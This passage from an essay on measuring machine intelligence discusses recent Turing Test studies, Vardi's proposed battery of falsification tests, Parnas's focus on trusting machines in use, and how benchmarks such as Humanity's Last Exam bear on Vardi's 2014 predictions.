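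The researchers gave some of the language models only background information about the game and brief instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| Machine | Students | Paid participants | Overall |
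|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed with the persona by the standard of chance, which Goostman fell well short of. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, in which GPT-5 scored 59 percent, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

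ELIZA's score weakens the case of both Parnas and the 2014 organisers. Interrogators could usually spot it, so passing is not trivial when they have a human to compare it with. But 23 percent is not far below the 30 percent threshold that Goostman became famous for passing. A program with a true rate of 23 percent has roughly a one in four chance of fooling at least nine of 30 judges, so an event like the one at the Royal Society could quite easily have declared a program from the 1960s a success.

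The persona results are probably the best evidence for Vardi. GPT-4.5 scored 36 percent without the persona and 73 percent with it, although its abilities had not doubled. GPT-4o scored about the same as ELIZA despite being able to do vastly more, so the test can badly underrate a capable system. GPT-4o's score is a much better example of this underrating than Turing's eccentricity. Some interrogators even chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, which suggests that being odd can help a program pass.

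Jones and Bergen do not accept that the models won by superficial tricks. To score above 50 percent, a machine has to seem more human than the real people it competes with, and slang alone would not be enough. They admit, however, that the people might have done as well if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They interpret the test as measuring humanlikeness rather than intelligence directly, which is close to Vardi's view.

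In a Finnish follow-up, *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions for imitating a human, instead of giving it a persona written by researchers. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers expected Finnish judges to identify the model, partly because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English. But 17 of the 36 judges were right at the end, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. With so few games, the study could have missed a modest real advantage for the judges. Still, Warwick and Shah wrote in 2015 that fooling someone for 20 minutes was extremely difficult, which is no longer true.

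Many of the Finnish judges took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, which misled them more often than it helped. Software has done better than human judges on similar material. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had been right in 55 percent of these pairs. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, was right in 89 percent, so the conversations did contain signs of a machine that the interrogators missed.

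French's prediction has fared badly in tests with ordinary interrogators. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because models have learned from the large amount people have written about them. But Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. French had in mind an interrogator who would try anything to expose the machine, and he may still be right about that kind of test.

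Responding to the new results in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Marcus acknowledged that machines had become much better at mimicking people since 2014, but he denied that briefly fooling someone had ever been a measure of intelligence. Vardi had told Shah and Warwick in 2015 that the ability to generate humanlike dialogue is "at best an extremely narrow slice of intelligence".

That was a reasonable thing to say about Goostman, which could barely keep to a subject. It is harder to say about a model that can talk for an hour in Finnish on any subject the judge chooses, and Segersven and Henttonen argue that people who dismiss a pass as surface mimicry underestimate how much competence such a conversation takes. But people still play the game in a narrow way. Of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, 61 percent included small talk and only 12 percent included questions about knowledge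 or reasoning. Turing imagined interrogators who would ask for a sonnet or set a chess problem, but most interrogators in these games tried nothing like that.

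## What should count as machine intelligence?

Vardi rejected the Imitation Game but not the idea of testing machines, and in the second half of his 2014 column in Communications of the ACM, he suggested what might replace it. He proposed asking whether machines can act intelligently rather than whether they can think, since thinking may belong only to humans. The next step would be to work out what intelligent action consists of.

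The claim about thinking is partly a claim about words. We say that aeroplanes fly but not that ships swim, and we learn nothing about ships from that. If "think" works like "swim", we can refuse to say that machines think without denying them any ability. But the claim is in some tension with Vardi's materialism, which he reaffirmed in a podcast interview with Liron Shapira, *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*. If the brain is a machine, at least one kind of machine does think, and anyone who says that computers can't has to explain what brains have that computers lack.

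Vardi (2026) returned to this question in *Are AI minds genuine minds?*, the abstract of a March 2026 lecture. He wrote that recent progress requires us to re-examine it deeply, and that the answer depends on how we define consciousness and intelligence. He seems to think that behavior can settle whether a machine is intelligent but not whether it has a mind. He told Shapira that chatbots can fake empathy as well as anyone, but that his own empathy is a feeling inside him and not just a behavior.

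Vardi also said that AI so far lacks agency because it has no desires of its own to act on. Shapira asked for an objective test that AI systems would keep failing for this reason. Vardi responded by discussing how hard it is to test for consciousness, and didn't name a test. By the standard of his 2014 column this is a weakness, since a test should also be able to refute a claim about what machines lack.

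### How many tests?

Vardi wanted a set of falsification tests, each for a different aspect of intelligence. He did not say how many a machine would have to pass.

The number matters a great deal. Suppose there are 20 tests and a machine must pass them all. A person with a 90 percent chance of passing each one, independently of the others, would pass all 20 with probability

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

so the rule would declare most such people unintelligent. If one pass is enough, Deep Blue qualifies, and so does a pocket calculator if arithmetic is on the list. Any number in between needs a justification.

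Popper doesn't help much here. Almost everyone would lose to Deep Blue, but we don't conclude that they are unintelligent. Losing at chess refutes the claim that a player is good at chess, which is much narrower than the claim Vardi wanted to test.

It is also unclear whether separate successes add up to general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others, which is why psychologists can summarise the results in an IQ score. Machines need not show this pattern, and Deep Blue's skill at chess was no evidence that it could do anything else. When Vardi wrote that machines had passed tests in chess and in driving, he was counting the successes of different machines. That is a fair way to describe a research field, but evidence of general intelligence would have to come from one system taking all the tests, preferably including some that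 its designers had not prepared for.

Vardi himself slips back into thinking of intelligence as one quantity. He asked Shapira why, if we can build an intelligent machine, we should stop at an IQ of 100 instead of going to 200 or 300. But an IQ of 300 is hard to interpret for a machine whose abilities are very uneven.

Vardi called Turing's choice of test arbitrary, but he gave no reasons for his own examples of chess, driving, face recognition and text understanding. In the Shapira interview, he recalled that researchers long identified intelligence with reasoning, and remarked that any rat can tell cats from dogs. Recognising faces seems closer to what the rat does than to reasoning. He could hardly have defended a full list in a one-page column, but since he objected that Turing's choice was arbitrary, he needed to give some reason for his own.

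### Can we trust it to park a car?

Parnas, whose letter used ELIZA against the Turing Test, thought computer scientists should stop asking whether a machine can be intelligent, because he considered the question too vague to be worth the effort. He preferred to ask whether we can trust a computer to park a car. He developed the case in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, where he also asks whether a computer can safely control a car's speed when it is following another car.

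This looks much like Vardi's proposal, since both men replace one big question with many specific ones. But Parnas asks about trust, and a machine can do well on a test without being trustworthy.

Parnas's best example is a box that Robert Dupchak, a graduate student, built around 1964 to play penny matching. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random will win half the rounds on average, whatever the opponent does, but people fall into patterns. Dupchak's box recorded its opponent's moves and chose its own on the assumption that the patterns would repeat. It consistently beat Parnas and his colleagues, who thought it must be very intelligent. Yet anyone who knew how it worked could predict its next move and beat it. The box's score depended on what its opponent knew, much as a chatbot's score in the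 Imitation Game depends on the interrogator.

Parnas also examined a 1967 doctoral thesis on a program that supposedly understood drawings and typed questions about them. The author's demonstration went well, but Parnas then tried the program and repeatedly made it fail. Herbert Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users."

Even a long run of successes gives limited assurance. Suppose a car parks itself 1,000 times without a collision. If the true chance of a collision is *p* each time, the probability of such a clean record is

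(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which is still 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So the record doesn't rule out a collision in every 330 or so attempts, and that assumes the next car park is like the ones in the test.

Vardi could hardly object to this argument, because his field, verification, exists to establish more than tests can. But his proposal for judging intelligence uses a Popperian test, which can only refute a claim or fail to refute it. It therefore can't provide the assurance that Parnas wants from a machine in use.

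Parnas and Vardi disagree about what trust requires. Communications of the ACM printed Parnas's view that we can't trust a device unless we know how it works. Vardi told Steffen that he trusts aeroplanes without fully understanding them, and that he wants a justification for an AI recommendation, not an explanation. In Vardi and Steffen, he says that people can trust what they don't understand if, among other things, the industry behind it is responsible. Parnas could reply that aeronautical engineers understand the aeroplane, whereas nobody understands a large neural network in comparable detail. That is a good reply, although a strict version of his rule would also rule out trusting human drivers.

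Parnas's approach works well for deciding whether to use a particular machine, but less well for detecting generality. Asking only whether a program can translate a letter, and then whether it can write a sonnet, gives two useful answers but leaves open what it means that the same program can do both, which is what Vardi's big question is about. Parnas also wrote that neural networks can perform only simple tasks and that conventional programs are generally more efficient. These claims were a poor guide to the next decade, and his distrust of the methods may have made him too pessimistic about what they could do.

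### Who makes the rules?

In a letter objecting to the 2012 column, Schaefer argued that programs only follow rules. He compared intelligence to the sand that a founder uses to cast an object, and AI to the object that remains after the sand is gone. He saw AI as evidence that intelligence was once present. On this view, the IBM team deserves the credit for Deep Blue's win. Parnas likewise thought that the penny matcher showed Dupchak's intelligence, not the machine's.

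The idea is much older than either letter. Vardi's 2023 slides quote Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's proposed computer. She said it could not originate anything and could do only what we know how to order it to perform. Vardi has some sympathy for this view of ordinary computers. In IEEE Computer Society's *Finding the Beauty in Computer Science and Engineering* (2025), he calls the computer an "idiot savant" that for a long time needed directions in an unambiguous language, though he adds that AI may change this.

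Under Vardi's behavioral criterion, it doesn't matter where a machine's rules came from. People learn rules from their teachers too, and we still credit the pupil who uses them well. Vardi applied this criterion consistently to chess. McCarthy dismissed Deep Blue because of how it played, and Vardi reported that dismissal in Communications of the ACM, but he still counted chess as a test that machines had passed.

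Schaefer cited McCarthy's remark about the AI effect to support his view that people are right to stop calling a program AI once it works, because by then it is just an algorithm. But if explaining an ability shows that it was never intelligence, then explaining the brain would show that humans were never intelligent. Vardi's approach offers some protection against the AI effect, provided that people agree on the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise they can discount each success as it arrives, and having many tests gives them more chances to do so.

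Machine learning also weakens Schaefer's premise. Programmers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but they don't write the rules the trained network follows, and often can't say what those rules are. In a blog post reprinted in Communications of the ACM (2026), Carlos Baquero quotes a March 2026 note by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. Knuth had worked for several weeks on an open problem when he learned that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had solved it. Programmers couldn't have given the model a rule for that particular solution, because no one had found it yet.

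But Schaefer also asked who defines the problems and the tests of a solution, and this part of his letter has held up better. Knuth, for example, had the problem before Claude worked on it. Baquero distinguishes "agentic" science, in which a system designs and runs experiments while people mostly control its objectives, from "autonomous" science, in which the system also selects the problems. In 2026 he thought research was only just moving into the agentic stage. Vardi could answer that choosing a good problem is another ability to test, but somebody would still have to decide which problems were good.

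### The 2014 list, twelve years on

Vardi gave four examples and judged that machines had already passed the tests of chess and autonomous driving, were about to pass face recognition, and had yet to pass text understanding.

Vardi was right about chess, but his verdict on driving was premature. In 2014, driverless cars had crossed a desert and experimental cars were travelling on public roads with people ready to take over, but no company was selling rides without a driver. Waymo opened such a service to the public in 2020, in a limited area of Phoenix, Arizona. In a Hebrew interview with Avi Blizovsky (2026), *עתיד הבינה המלאכותית* ("The Future of Artificial Intelligence"), Vardi admitted that self-driving had advanced more slowly than he expected. He had thought that drivers would be among the first to lose their jobs to AI and mathematicians among the last to feel its effects. Now young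 researchers in mathematical fields are asking him what place they will have.

The mistake about driving supports Parnas. "Autonomous driving" isn't a test until somebody specifies the roads, the weather and the acceptable rate of accidents. A machine may pass on an empty desert trail and fail in a city, and Vardi gave a one-word verdict without saying which he meant.

Face recognition went as he predicted. In 2014, Facebook's DeepFace could tell whether two photographs showed the same person with 97.35 percent accuracy, just below the human score of about 97.5 percent. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63 percent the next year. But a program that beats people at comparing pairs can still be unsafe as the sole basis for an arrest. If it wrongly matches only one pair of different faces in 1,000, and the police use it to compare one photograph with a million others, it will produce about 1,000 false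 matches.

Vardi named no test for text understanding, but a good one already existed. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences that differ by a word. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't reveal the answer, so the reader apparently has to know something about trophies and suitcases. By 2019, language models answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly, but few researchers concluded that the models understood text as people do. Their doubts could be an example of the AI effect, or they may have reasonably decided that the test was easier than it looked. ChatGPT later failed on Haigh's altered Monty Hall puzzles in a similar way, so the doubts had some basis.

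Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder test. Experts in many disciplines wrote its questions, which have definite, checkable answers. Phan and colleagues reported in "Humanity's Last Exam" (January 2025) that the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

The two figures make the change look somewhat larger than it was. The exam's makers had tested the proposed questions on leading models and generally discarded those the models could answer, so a low first score was almost guaranteed. Claude Fable 5.2 could also use other programs as tools while it worked. But neither point comes close to explaining a rise of 66 percentage points. The makers have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and "Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5" (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5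 scored 68 percent on it in independent testing.

A high score shows that a model can work out or recall answers that experts already have, but not that it can find a question worth asking or carry a project through. Claude Fable 5.2 did much worse on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index, which is good evidence for Vardi's view that no single test is enough. On text understanding, a system that regularly misread difficult questions could not score 74.2 percent on them. If behavior is the criterion, it is hard to see why Vardi should still say that machines have yet to pass.

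### Fast and slow thinking

Vardi's 2014 list omits the ability to combine two kinds of thinking. About a year after ChatGPT appeared, he told Steffen that he was trying to join fast, automatic thinking, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, with slow, deliberate thinking, which Kahneman called System 2. A driver uses System 1 to recognise a stop sign and System 2 to apply the rule that requires stopping. People move between the two without noticing. Vardi thought that machine learning had made most of its progress in System 1 and that the challenge was to combine it with logical reasoning.

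In the simplest version, a neural network detects a stop sign in the camera image, and a separate program applies the rule that the car must stop. This design is attractive because engineers can prove that the car will always brake when the network detects a sign. They can't prove in the same way that the network will detect every sign, and if it misses one in 1,000, the rule will not stop the car at that one.

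Language models have since become much better at deliberate reasoning, without engineers having to write the rules of logic into them. Knuth called Claude Opus 4.6 a "hybrid reasoning model", meaning it can answer at once or first work through a problem at length. This progress at least partly answers Vardi's challenge, though not in the way his research would lead us to expect. A model that uses a calculator or a proof checker comes closer to his design, because part of the work follows explicit rules.

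Vardi was still not convinced that making language models larger would be enough. In the Shapira interview, he mentioned Yann LeCun's argument that AI needs models of the world and not just of language, and Judea Pearl's argument that AI has made too little progress in understanding cause and effect. He was willing to bet money that machines would not surpass the human brain in every economically relevant way by 2030, but he would not bet against their doing so by 2050.

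### Extending minds or imitating them

Vardi has also come to ask what intelligent machines are for. His 2023 slides contrast two aims. The philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined an instrument that would strengthen the mind far more than lenses strengthen the eyes. Turing, as Vardi reads him, wanted machines that nobody could distinguish from people. Vardi sides with Leibniz, and in a later column, *Homo Ratiocinator (Reckoning Human)*, he calls for machines that augment human intelligence rather than replace it.

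The contrast between Turing and Leibniz is less sharp than Vardi makes it. Turing used imitation as a test, but it wasn't necessarily his goal. Leibniz dreamed of a universal language in which machines could derive all logical relationships by calculation, and such a machine would do people's reasoning for them rather than assist it as spectacles assist sight. Vardi's 2014 column described the way forward as identifying aspects of intelligent behavior and finding ways to mechanize them, which sounds more like replacement than augmentation. He now accepts some of the blame, and told Shapira that his argument could be taken as a criticism of himself and his field.

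In his July 2026 column in Communications of the ACM, Vardi reports that senior software developers are delighted with how much AI coding tools increase their productivity, while jobs for junior developers are disappearing. The same tools that extend the minds of skilled developers leave others with fewer chances to acquire those skills.

If augmentation is the goal, tests should not only measure machines on their own but also compare people working with the machine to people working without it, and then measure how the first group performs once the machine is taken away. Vardi has a personal reason to care about that last test. He does not use AI to write, because he finds out what he thinks by writing, and he worries that young people who always have such help may never learn to think hard.
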